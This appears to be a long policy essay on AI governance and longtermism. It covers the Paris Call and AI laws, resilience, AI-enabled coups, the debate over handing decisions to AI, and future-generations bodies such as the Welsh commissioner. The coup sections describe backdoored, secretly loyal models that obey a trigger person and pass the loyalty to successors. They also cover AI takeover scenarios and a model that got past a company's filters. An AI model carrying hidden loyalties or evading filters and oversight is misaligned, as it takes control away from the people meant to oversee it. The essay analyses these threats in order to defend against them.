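The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a declaration on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

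Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). British prime minister Andy Burnham then proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. His office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies.

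Very little of this is binding. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, the company explains how it meets the requirements of the Californian law and the EU's code for general-purpose AI. These are among the few rules here that an outside authority stands behind:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What happens to someone who ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Law. Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation |
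| EU AI Act | Law. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce severe risks. The code is a voluntary way to comply | The European Commission can fine them |
| OpenAI's reviews and vetoes | Company policy | The company decides |
| Paris Call | Signed declaration, with no deadlines or common limits | Criticism |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Proposal | Nothing |
| Guterres's global framework | Appeal to governments | Nothing |
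| Manchester Compact | Proposal for 2027 | Nothing |

Neither law limits how capable a model may be. Everything in the table that would set such a limit is still only a proposal.

Older treaties show that binding agreements can work. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. They knew exactly which chemicals to ban, and industry found substitutes. But the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it while building up a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

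AI has more in common with the second case, because a country that cheated could gain a decisive advantage and might leave little evidence. The largest data centres would be hard to hide from inspectors because they use as much electricity as a city. But if better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a dangerous model, smaller sites will eventually be enough. A treaty based on data centres might therefore work only for some years, and its value to people in 2200 would depend on what researchers did in that time.

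Companies that agree to slow down can also face legal trouble. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow development has helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back products, and companies could easily present a cartel as a safety measure. A legal limit set by a government and open to challenge in court would avoid much of this problem.

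### Surviving a disaster

Resilience means limiting the harm from a disaster and recovering afterwards. It protects future people by preventing a global catastrophe from becoming an existential one. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament expected about one AI catastrophe in four to kill everyone. If preparations halved that fraction, the experts' estimate of extinction risk would fall from 3% to 1.5%, even if catastrophes were just as likely.

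Defences against pandemics work whether a virus comes from a terrorist with an AI model, a laboratory accident or a farm. Suppose each infected person would infect three others on average. If cleaner indoor air, masks and rapid tests prevent 70% of those infections, each person infects only 0.9 others and the outbreak shrinks. If they prevent only half, each person infects 1.5 others and the outbreak keeps growing, but more slowly, which leaves more time to develop and distribute vaccines. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from COVID-19 in their first year. A designer who knew about the defences could try to make a virus that evades them, so they may work less well against a designed virus than experience with natural diseases suggests.

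Useful preparations for cyberattacks include tested backups, quick software repairs, and equipment that people can run by hand. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours by going to the substations and working the switches manually. This would have been much harder in a country that had removed its manual controls to save money.

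Food reserves would help after a war or a collapse in trade. An adult needs the energy in about 0.6 kilograms of grain a day, so world stocks of roughly 900 million tonnes would feed eight billion people for about six months if none went to animals and ships could deliver the grain. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated that smoke from a nuclear war between the US and Russia could cause years of poor harvests and a famine that killed more than five billion people. Reserves alone could not cover so long a gap, but they could feed people while farmers switched to hardier crops.

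The case for special shelters is weaker. Nick Beckstead's *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015) argues that they would rarely determine whether humanity recovers. Most disasters would leave many survivors elsewhere, and the very worst could kill the people in the shelters too. An engineered pandemic is one of the likelier exceptions, because people who sealed themselves in before it spread could wait for it to end.

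In the pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues, existing institutions could handle parts of a biological or cyber crisis without special preparation, but they were much less ready for a loss of control over AI or a concentration of power. The UK's national risk assessment makes this worse by leaving out emerging risks more than two years away.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should ignore probabilities of extinction from AI, and that resilience should come before restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly. That would leave time to build defences. They also think that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. A model that helps to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a salesperson from a thief, but the recipient's email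 filter and bank have more information. They argue that restrictions on who may build or share powerful AI would be hard to enforce as costs fall, and would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that one failure or bad decision could affect everyone.

The argument is strong for phishing and many other kinds of attack, but weaker when the danger starts inside the company that builds the system. The model that got past OpenAI's filters in September had no customers, so the slow spread of AI through the economy offered no protection from it. Some defences also take much longer to build than the attacks they are meant to stop. For example, installing better ventilation in a country's schools and offices could take ten years.

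Grain, vaccines and backups would not restore control to people who had lost it, either. Suppose two-thirds of the 3% extinction risk came from AI systems that nobody could stop. Halving the other third would lower the total only to 2.5%, and would do nothing about a future in which people survived without any power. Narayanan and Kapoor also count a free press and other foundations of democracy as part of resilience. Strengthening these in time could help against gradual disempowerment, but would help little against a sudden takeover.

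### How the four compare

Sceptics and worried experts could agree on many defences against pandemics and cyberattacks, which are useful even without AI. They could probably also agree on testing, since it disrupts little and produces evidence that might change minds on either side. They would disagree most about strict limits on capability. A government would have to impose such limits before it knew whether AI was safe, and if AI turned out to be safe, the limits could delay new medicines by years. Particular projects could differ from these general judgements.

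| Action | Threats covered | Speed | Can people reverse it? | Dependence on uncertain forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Mainly AI takeover, with some protection against misuse | Monitors help now, but reliable aims may take many years | People can stop funding it, but cannot withdraw published methods | Moderate, because the choice between quick and slow projects depends on when advanced AI arrives |
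| Tests and stopping rules | AI takeover, biological weapons, cyberattacks | Days to months | Yes, and a company under pressure can do so too easily | Low for tests, higher for deciding which results should stop work |
| Shared limits | AI takeover, misuse, and dangerous races between companies or states | Months for companies, years for a treaty | Yes, but slowly, once an international body exists | High |
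| Resilience | Pandemics, cyberattacks and war, but not a sudden AI takeover | Months for stockpiles, years for buildings | Mostly | Low |

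## Preventing permanent seizures of power and fixed values

People could avoid extinction and still lose the ability to correct their mistakes. In 1800, slavery was legal in most of the world and almost no women could vote. If an AI had enforced that year's laws ever since, humanity might have survived and grown rich, but both would still be true today. Today's laws and values presumably contain mistakes too. Advanced AI could make them harder to correct by preventing many of the events that have ended bad regimes, such as mutinies and the deaths of dictators.

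### How a small group could take power

In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of them moved slowly or avoided using force, which robot soldiers built to obey the president would not have done. Legislators got into the building and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, less than three hours after it began.

Rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection. If AI does these people's work, a leader could have it built to obey one person instead of the law or the office that person holds.

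The loyalty could also be secret. An engineer or company boss could train a model to behave normally until a particular person asks for help, then sell it to the army and the civil service. If the model helps build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them.

A small group could also keep the most powerful AI to itself. If a company developed a model that was better than any human at strategy, hacking and weapons design, it could run a million copies before anyone outside knew the model existed. The company would then have more capacity for this work than any defence ministry could match.

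A human coup would also make an AI takeover more likely. The plotters would have to trust AI systems with weapons and remove the people who could stop those systems, and an AI system with hidden aims would need the same conditions. Elected governments may also decay without a coup. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel considered this a real possibility if AI advances rapidly.

### Testing the safeguards

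William MacAskill summarises the main safeguards in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). Suppose a president who has lost an election wants to stay in office, and AI systems run most of the army's drones.

One safeguard is to require AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. For example, an AI controlling drones would refuse a president's order to surround parliament. But the president could split the plan into requests that look harmless, such as requests for a map of the building, the legislators' travel plans and a test of the city's emergency power cuts. A friendly court could also declare the order legal. And safety researchers want AI systems to let the people in charge correct them, so a president in that position could have the refusal trained away.

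The rules therefore need to cover who can change the system. MacAskill wants security strong enough to limit even senior executives' access. If any change to the drones' AI needs approval from the defence ministry, a court and a parliamentary committee, a president who controls only the ministry can't retrain the drones. This protection fails if the president has also appointed the judges and belongs to the party that runs the committee.

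Testing could reveal a model's secret loyalty. If three independent audits each have a 70% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one will is about 97%. But if all three use the same method and would miss the same trigger, the chance is still 70%. Auditors should therefore use different methods, and they need access to the model's training data and internal activity.

Buying military AI from several companies limits what any one of them can do. Suppose each supplier's AI has an independent 5% chance of being secretly loyal to someone. With one supplier, there is a 5% chance that someone secretly controls every drone. With three, the chance that all the drones are disloyal falls to one in 8,000, but the chance that at least some are rises to 14%. A coup is then less likely to succeed completely and more likely to lead to fighting. Using several suppliers does not protect against the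 president if every company's drones obey the commander-in-chief.

Oversight by several branches of government, and public reports on what AI can do, would help outsiders notice a dangerous model before anyone used it. The reports would have to be frequent, because if the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold between one annual report and the next.

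No single one of these safeguards would stop the president. Control over who can change the systems seems the most important, because without it the president could remove the refusals and add a new loyalty after the audits.

### MacAskill's proposals

MacAskill's wider aim is to keep humanity's options open until people understand the choices better, and to choose well when a decision can't wait.

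The biggest such choice may be who builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The builders would decide whom it obeys, so MacAskill thinks the company or government in charge could become something like a world government. He would prefer a project shared by several countries, or one country with power spread widely inside it. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could use their place in the chip supply chain to bargain for a share of control. He also argues that the leading country should want to share the gains, because a guaranteed 80% of an enormous gain is better than an 80% chance of all of it. The first 80% is worth far more to a country than the last 20%.

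MacAskill would also like to slow the period in which AI rapidly improves its successors. The US and China would each be tempted to cheat on an agreement to slow down, but he expects each to detect the other's cheating quickly, and countries have more reason to cooperate when they can punish cheating later. The leaders of both countries also have reason to fear an economy that doubles every six months.

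Space matters because the sun emits more than a billion times the energy that reaches Earth. A country or company that captured even a small part of it could outgrow everyone else without using force. In a shorter summary of his proposals for Forethought, MacAskill calls the likely rule "seizers keepers" and wants a shared interpretation of the Outer Space Treaty that makes such seizures clearly illegal.

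The rights of AI systems could affect even more beings, because AI systems can be copied much faster than people can have children. If the law treats them purely as property and some can suffer, the suffering could be vast. But if 100 billion AI systems could vote alongside eight billion people, they would hold 93% of the votes. MacAskill admits he doesn't know what a good society with both would look like. He expects companies to train their systems not to ask for rights, so the fact that they don't ask would not prove that they shouldn't have them.

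His last group of proposals would improve collective reasoning. AI could check facts, make forecasts and help negotiators reach a deal. He worries about persuasive AI and large numbers of plausible but false arguments, yet thinks people are more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much. He also favours better voting methods, such as approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable.

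Some of this is concrete enough to begin now:

| Aim | What someone could do now | What nobody has worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent autocracy | Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and require outside approval for changes to it | How citizens keep their influence once the state no longer needs their work |
| Slow AI's improvement of its successors | Require safety tests for AI used in AI research | How the US and China could verify a limit on software research |
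| Set rules for space | Add a clause to new space laws that makes claims outside the solar system depend on international agreement | How to divide the resources fairly |
| Settle AI rights | Put a general commitment to AI welfare into government and company policies | Whether AI systems should own property or vote |
| Improve collective reasoning | Set up an agency that rates models on whether they improve users' judgement | How to get politicians to change the voting system that elected them |

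The steps in the middle column are modest, and a government could take most of them without accepting longtermism. MacAskill calls the proposals a proof of concept and expects many to turn out misguided or even harmful. For example, helping democracies stay ahead in AI could speed up an arms race.

### What an expiry date protects

MacAskill wants major new laws and institutions to lapse unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. More recently, the members of Intelsat, the project that built the first global communications satellite network, started with interim agreements. They began negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the US to join.

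Suppose a parliament passes a law in 2027 that makes AI systems property, which their owners may treat however they like. There is a 30% chance that the law is a terrible mistake because some of the systems can suffer, and scientists will know by 2047. If the law is permanent, owners will fight any change, so parliament has only a 10% chance of correcting a mistake. If the law expires in 2047, owners will have to win a new vote to keep it, and the chance of correction rises to 60%. But the expiry date also creates a 15% chance that a good law lapses because the parties can't agree, and uncertainty about the vote discourages some useful investment.

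| Expected loss | Permanent law | Law that expires in 2047 |
|---|---|---|
| A bad law stays (a loss of 100) | 0.3 × 0.9 × 100 = 27 | 0.3 × 0.4 × 100 = 12 |
| A good law lapses (a loss of 20) | 0 | 0.7 × 0.15 × 20 = 2.1 |
| Investment that never happens | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 27 | 16.1 |

With these invented figures, the expiry date is worth having if the chance of a mistake is above about 9%. This result depends mostly on whether the 2047 vote is a real opportunity to change the law. In 2001 the US Congress set 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions to expire, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. If an expiry date raised the chance of correction only from 10% to 15%, the total loss would be 29.6 and the permanent law would be slightly better.

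A treaty on space resources needs different treatment. Suppose that in 2027 countries agree not to claim asteroids without international approval, and the treaty expires in 2047. The country with the best rockets that year could refuse to renew it and claim the asteroids it wanted. Knowing this, its companies might start building mining ships in 2040. Unlike the lapse of the AI law, which would return a decision to voters, the lapse of the treaty would let one country make a decision that nobody else could reverse.

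The treaty's drafters could instead schedule a review and keep the ban in force until countries agree on a replacement, as with the ban on mining in Antarctica. From 2048, any country with a vote under the Antarctic Treaty can call a conference to review the mining ban, but the ban can't end unless binding rules on mining are ready to replace it.

Twenty years may also be far too long if AI speeds up social change. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after the world has done a certain amount of computing. Expiry dates protect people from inertia and from lobbying by wealthy owners, but they won't restrain a ruler who can ignore the law, so they have to come with safeguards against coups.

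### Objections to keeping options open

Nobody can reliably tell which early decisions will last. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 repeatedly refers to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", although the other bodies in the solar system hold vastly more resources than the Moon. MacAskill thinks this suggests that small changes in wording could matter a great deal later. It also suggests that drafters can't foresee which words will matter. If one clause in 200 will eventually govern something important and nobody knows which, it makes sense to add a review date to all 200, but not to spend years of diplomacy on each. The objection is therefore much stronger against detailed rules for distant galaxies than against review dates and the separation of powers.

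Waiting can also preserve a bad arrangement. A parliament that postpones the question of AI rights leaves AI systems as property. If they can suffer, they suffer throughout the delay, while the companies that own them grow richer and harder to overrule. Postponing rules for space similarly favours whoever gets there first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a related point about present policy in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), writing that transparency laws and export controls on chips preserve options but "are not enough".

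Delay may also deprive people, now and in the future, of the benefits of AI. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a five-year delay would lead to 30 million more deaths. But if the delay also lowered the chance of extinction by half a percentage point, it would save an expected 40 million of the eight billion people alive today. For later generations, missing five years of benefits out of a thousand is a loss of 0.5%, so even a small increase in the chance that the thousand years are free would make up for it.

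This reply doesn't work for a permanent ban. Without advanced AI, people might never cure some diseases or learn to prevent the natural disasters that could eventually kill them, and a ban that nobody could lift would itself be a lock-in. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, avoids this problem by proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

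### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

People could permanently lose control without a coup if they willingly handed decisions to AI and later found they could not take them back. In November 2026, the leaders of the main AI companies argued in public about whether anyone should want this.

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars, in that once AI prevents disasters better than any person can, people who insist on staying in control are choosing to let more people die. Mills relied on anonymous sources for the employees' views but quoted Amodei directly. In February, Amodei said that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives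 or safety are at stake. He also said that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Amodei distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI doing tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talk about human control while building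 much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

Outsiders disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) found it consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objects that nobody voted for the attempt to build machines that replace people, whoever ends up in charge of them.

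Some people in the industry do hold the view that Amodei rejects, though often out of resignation. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He said he would have preferred a different outcome, but this one was "still much better than what I actually fear most", which was that everyone might die. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation the "silent consensus". In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people share it because they think it inevitable, not because they think it good. He rejects it, and points out that people who held it five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment than it has. This is some evidence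 that AI displaces people more slowly than it improves, but it covers only systems that still need a lot of human help. Ball accepts that he could be wrong if companies run entirely by AI start to outcompete those run by people.

Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is useful, but handing over enough tasks can amount to handing over government. Suppose a finance ministry lets AI check tax returns, then draft the tax rules, then set the rates because its forecasts are better. Parliament can still overrule it, but after twenty years no official remembers how to do the work. AI companies face the same problem with their own research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to Anthropic's code in September. Amodei says that letting Claude build its successors without human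 supervision would be unsafe, but he has not said how much supervision is enough.

Mowshowitz thinks that none of the companies has a workable plan for keeping people in control, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. Short of that, a government could at least check whether it can take decisions back from AI. A city can ban driverless cars and still get around because it has people who can drive. The finance ministry could keep the same kind of ability by having its staff set a budget without AI every year, and the AI's authority over tax rates could expire unless parliament voted to renew it.

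## Laws and institutions that represent future people

People who haven't been born can't vote, sue or go on strike. A minister who restricts a risky AI product may lose votes from people who want it now, and gains none from the people in 2100 whom the restriction protects. Several countries have responded by making someone responsible for future people's interests.

Tyler John and William MacAskill describe the causes of short-term policy in a chapter of Cargill and John's *The Long View* (2021). Officials often know little about the future, and they care more about people they know than about strangers who don't exist yet. Elections and short budget cycles discourage even well-informed, well-meaning officials from acting for the long term. Voters also have reason to distrust long-term promises, because a later government can spend the money on something else. A research office could better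 inform officials but would do little to change the incentives that elections create.

| Design | Main powers | What it would take to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner (Wales) | Advise, investigate and require a reply | A new law |
| Parliamentary committee (Finland) | Question ministers and advise other committees | A decision by parliament |
| Ombudsman (Hungary, 2008–2011) | Investigate complaints, challenge permits and comment on bills | A new constitution and law, which parliament passed |
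| Constitutional court (Germany) | Strike down laws | Two-thirds majorities in both chambers to change the constitution |
| UN declaration | None | Nothing, since governments can ignore it |

### The Welsh commissioner

The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* requires public bodies to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. It applies to 55 bodies, according to Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026). They must work towards seven goals, which range from prosperity to a thriving Welsh language. They must also think long term, prevent problems, involve the public, work with others, and check how their plans affect one another.

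An independent commissioner advises these bodies and can open a formal investigation, called a section 20 review. A body under review has to provide evidence and respond to the recommendations, but it doesn't have to carry them out.

The decision most often linked to the Act is First Minister Mark Drakeford's refusal in June 2019 to build a 23-kilometre motorway south of Newport. Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019) reports that a planning inspector had found a "compelling case" for the road, and that the government had already spent £114 million developing it. Sophie Howe, then the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, welcomed the refusal in a 2019 statement and called the plan a "short-term, 20th century solution".

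The Act may have had less to do with the decision than its supporters think. The decision letter, *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor Around Newport* (Drakeford, 2019), gives as reasons for refusing the road that the government could not afford it and that it would damage protected wetlands. Drakeford listed the government's well-being objectives among his considerations, but cited the Act's duties only to say that refusing the road would not breach them.

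The decision to cancel the M4 relief road, the Act's most famous success, may not last a generation, either. *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study into M4 road* (Nation.Cymru, 2026) reports that a new government has announced an 18-month study of road improvements around Newport. The options could include a new motorway, according to a BBC report quoted in *In search of the least best solution* (Ames, 2026). Labour, which cancelled the road, now wants one too, according to *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road after axing plans* (Groves, 2026). *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans* (Price, 2026) reports that the present commissioner, Derek Walker, urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards".

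*Fit for the Future?* (2026), a report by the Welsh Parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee, reviewed the Act's first ten years and found mixed progress. The Auditor General had reported that the Act was influencing long-term planning, but that some public bodies gave it little or no explicit thought. Several witnesses said it was hard to prove that the Act had caused any particular decision. The committee's staff also consulted nearly 350 members of the public, most of whom knew little about the Act.

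The commissioner's budget is £1.6 million a year, about £1 for every £19,000 that the Welsh public sector spends. Commissioners had opened only two section 20 reviews by the time the committee reported in March 2026, partly because the reviews are expensive. Future Generations Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026) is about another, Project Ynni. Howe told the committee that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to get a public body to act, so the number of reviews may understate the power's effect.

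Walker's office now treats AI as a critical focus. Price (2026), in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*, reports that in November 2026 he called for Wales to stop approving AI data centres until it has national guidance and safeguards. Welsh ministers can influence where companies build data centres, but the UK Parliament holds most of the powers needed to regulate the AI that companies develop in them.

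### Finland, Hungary and Germany

Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Each government gives parliament a report on long-term issues once a term, and the committee's 17 members draft the response. The committee rarely handles bills, which lets members of rival parties discuss distant problems without defending a vote but also makes the committee weak. It ensures that parliament regularly debates the long term, but it's hard to name a law it has changed.

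Hungary's ombudsman for future generations had much stronger powers. Sándor Fülöp, who took office in 2008, could investigate complaints from the public, demand documents and challenge environmental permits. His office opposed a straw-burning power plant planned near the Tokaj wine region, a World Heritage site. Local winemakers also fought the plant, which was never built. Hungary merged its separate ombudsmen into one office in 2012, when a new constitution took effect. A deputy there still works on future generations, but without an independent office.

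Israel's commissioner for future generations could delay legislation. The post lasted for one term, from 2001 to 2006.

Germany's constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life with future generations in mind, though it creates no special representative for them. A 2019 climate law required a 55% cut in emissions by 2030 and left the path after that largely open. Young people and others sued, and in March 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled part of the law unconstitutional. The judges reasoned that Germany could emit only a limited amount of carbon dioxide if it was to meet its climate commitments, and that the law allowed most of it to be used up by 2030. They warned that the cuts needed afterwards could then be drastic enough to restrict almost every kind of freedom. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target to 65% and moved the date for net zero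 emissions from 2050 to 2045.

The ruling protected the future freedom of people already alive, but it did not give unborn people rights that someone could enforce for them. A similar case about AI would also be harder to win, because scientists can estimate how much carbon a country has left to emit, but nobody can say how much more AI risk it can take. The best case would probably be against a law that let the government deploy AI systems it could never withdraw, since today's children would lose the power to reverse that decision.

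### The UN declaration

In September 2024, the members of the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to the Pact for the Future. They promised to take account of the long-term effects of their decisions and to make more use of forecasting and planning. The declaration isn't binding, and its main follow-up is a review meeting during the General Assembly session that begins in 2028. Walker's office says the Welsh Act helped to bring about the declaration, but it's hard to name a national decision that the declaration has changed.

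The Global Digital Compact, another annex to the same pact, has had a more visible result. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, both based on the compact.

### Proposals that no country has tried

John and MacAskill want countries to create permanent "futures assemblies". Each would have 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens, who would serve full-time for about two years on a salary like a legislator's. They would choose their own topics, call expert witnesses and advise the government on behalf of future generations. They wouldn't need to win elections or raise campaign money, so they'd have less reason to favour quick results. If 100 members each earned £95,000 a year, their pay alone would be about six times the Welsh commissioner's whole budget.

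Ordinary citizens' assemblies provide some evidence that this could work. Ireland's 2016 assembly helped bring about the referendum that removed the country's constitutional ban on abortion, but its members were deciding about people who could tell them what they wanted. In a closer test in the Japanese town of Yahaba, organisers asked some residents to discuss local policy as if they were living in 2060. These residents tended to favour longer-term projects than those who spoke for the present. This suggests that explicitly asking participants to speak for future people can change their priorities, at least over a few decades and on familiar subjects such as water pipes.

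John and MacAskill also want legislators to publish a "posterity impact statement" for any bill with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years. In the strict version, those who propose a harmful bill would have to pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. For AI, the premium would depend on whose forecast the insurer used. If the damage were £1 trillion, the premium would be £3.8 billion using the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast from the 2022 tournament and £30 billion using the AI experts' 3%.

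John and MacAskill's most radical idea, which they call speculative, is an upper house of parliament that represents only future generations and can block bills. Its members' pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out decades later. A member who served in 2030 might have her pension set in 2060, which gives her a reason to care about 2060 but not 2200. To address this, they propose that the house of 2060 set her pension, knowing that the house of 2090 will judge it in turn. This could extend members' concern further into the future, but it could also lead each house to reward earlier members who shared its opinions.

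### Official assessments of long-range risk

The UK government keeps a confidential National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a national risk register based on it. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the assessment leaves out emerging risks with an estimated likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year and those beyond its two-year horizon. It also treats AI as a chronic problem that makes other risks worse, rather than as a possible cause of a sudden emergency.

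The likelihood rule alone would not exclude an AI catastrophe. The sceptics in the 2023 study gave a 0.12% chance of extinction or collapse from AI by 2100. Spread evenly over those years, that is about 1 in 64,000 a year, which is above the threshold. The two-year horizon is the greater obstacle, because someone who expects the danger to begin in 2035 can see almost no chance of a catastrophe by 2028.

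The UK also looks further ahead through *AI Scenarios 2030*, a government study that describes five possible worlds. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the study doesn't identify the capabilities the government would need in each one. A separate National Capabilities Assessment tested all 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities in 2026. Officials could combine the two exercises to get a list of what to prepare.

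In the US, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess threats to human civilisation over the next 30 years. It also requires plans for keeping people alive and essential services running after a catastrophe.

RAND carried out the first assessment and published it in October 2024. It covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. The researchers could estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth and supervolcanoes erupt, but they had no comparable record for AI. They expected AI to act partly by making other threats worse. They concluded that the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change were rising or could rise within a decade.

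The Act calls for a new report every ten years, which is reasonable for volcanoes but far too infrequent for AI. In the two years after RAND published its assessment, the length of software tasks that public models could complete grew from under an hour to as much as 27 hours.

Good research does not guarantee an institution continued funding. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 studies between 1972 and 1995, when Congress closed it. John and MacAskill cite a 1990 survey in which 91% of congressional staff called the office's reports useful or very useful.

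### A frontier AI law under the Welsh duty

Suppose the whole UK adopted a duty like the Welsh one, and ministers were drafting a law to make companies test their most advanced models. A basic version would require tests before a model's public release. A stricter version would also cover models that companies use only internally, and would cost an extra £200 million a year.

In this example, which uses invented figures, officials estimate that the stricter version would lower the yearly chance of a £2 trillion disaster by 0.002 percentage points for ten years, then by 0.02 points as AI systems become more powerful. Officials might look only ten years ahead if they had no duty to future people. The duty would make that hard to defend, and they might choose 25 years, the minimum in a future generations bill that Lord John Bird introduced in the UK Parliament in 2020. The bill never became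 law.

| | Over 10 years | Over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of the stricter version | £2 billion | £5 billion |
| Expected damage it prevents | £0.4 billion | £6.4 billion |

The stricter version looks wasteful over ten years but worthwhile over 25. Discounting at the Treasury's standard rate of 3.5% would narrow the gap in the second column but not reverse the result.

The duty would also require ministers drafting the law to consult the public, explain how the law prevents harm instead of just punishing it, and consider its effects on jobs and energy. The commissioner could publish advice or open a review, and ministers would have to respond to any recommendations from a review. Campaigners could also ask a court to check whether ministers had taken the long term into account. Caer Smyth, a law lecturer at Cardiff University, told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee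 that some of the Welsh duties appear open to this kind of challenge. But nobody has yet used the Act to overturn a decision, and a court would probably tell ministers to reconsider, not to choose the stricter version.

Ministers could therefore do all of this and still pass the basic version. The duty would not apply to AI companies or settle whether 0.02 percentage points was a sensible estimate. A company that opposed the stricter law could submit its own forecast of 0.001 points, and the commissioner would have no better evidence than anyone else. The main benefit would be that ministers who ignored the 25-year figures would have to do so publicly.

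### Who speaks for people whose wishes are unknown?

Future people can't correct or replace their representative, so a commissioner could present ordinary political opinions as their wishes and nobody could prove otherwise. Future Generations Wales begins its 2026 report with a message from Ameerah, an imaginary ten-year-old living in 2050, who thanks people today for clean air and difficult decisions. She seems to share all the commissioner's views, but a real child of 2050 might have wanted the motorway. Even its effect on the wetlands was disputed. The inspector expected the government's replacement habitat to leave them larger and healthier in the medium term, while Drakeford expected permanent damage.

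One reply is that some of future people's wishes are easy to guess. Almost no one in 2100 will want an earlier generation to have released an engineered virus or let a dictator take permanent control. A body that deals only with irreversible harms therefore has to guess much less than one with seven broad goals. The other reply is that an adviser leaves the decision to people whom voters can remove. This is a good defence of the Welsh commissioner and of futures assemblies, but not of an upper house that could block laws on behalf of future people.

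But weaker bodies are easier to ignore. Mick Antoniw, a Labour member of the Welsh parliament, warned that the Act could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise", according to the Caerphilly Observer. John and MacAskill, however, argue that reformers should start with modest offices and build support, because the more powerful ones in Hungary and Israel didn't survive.

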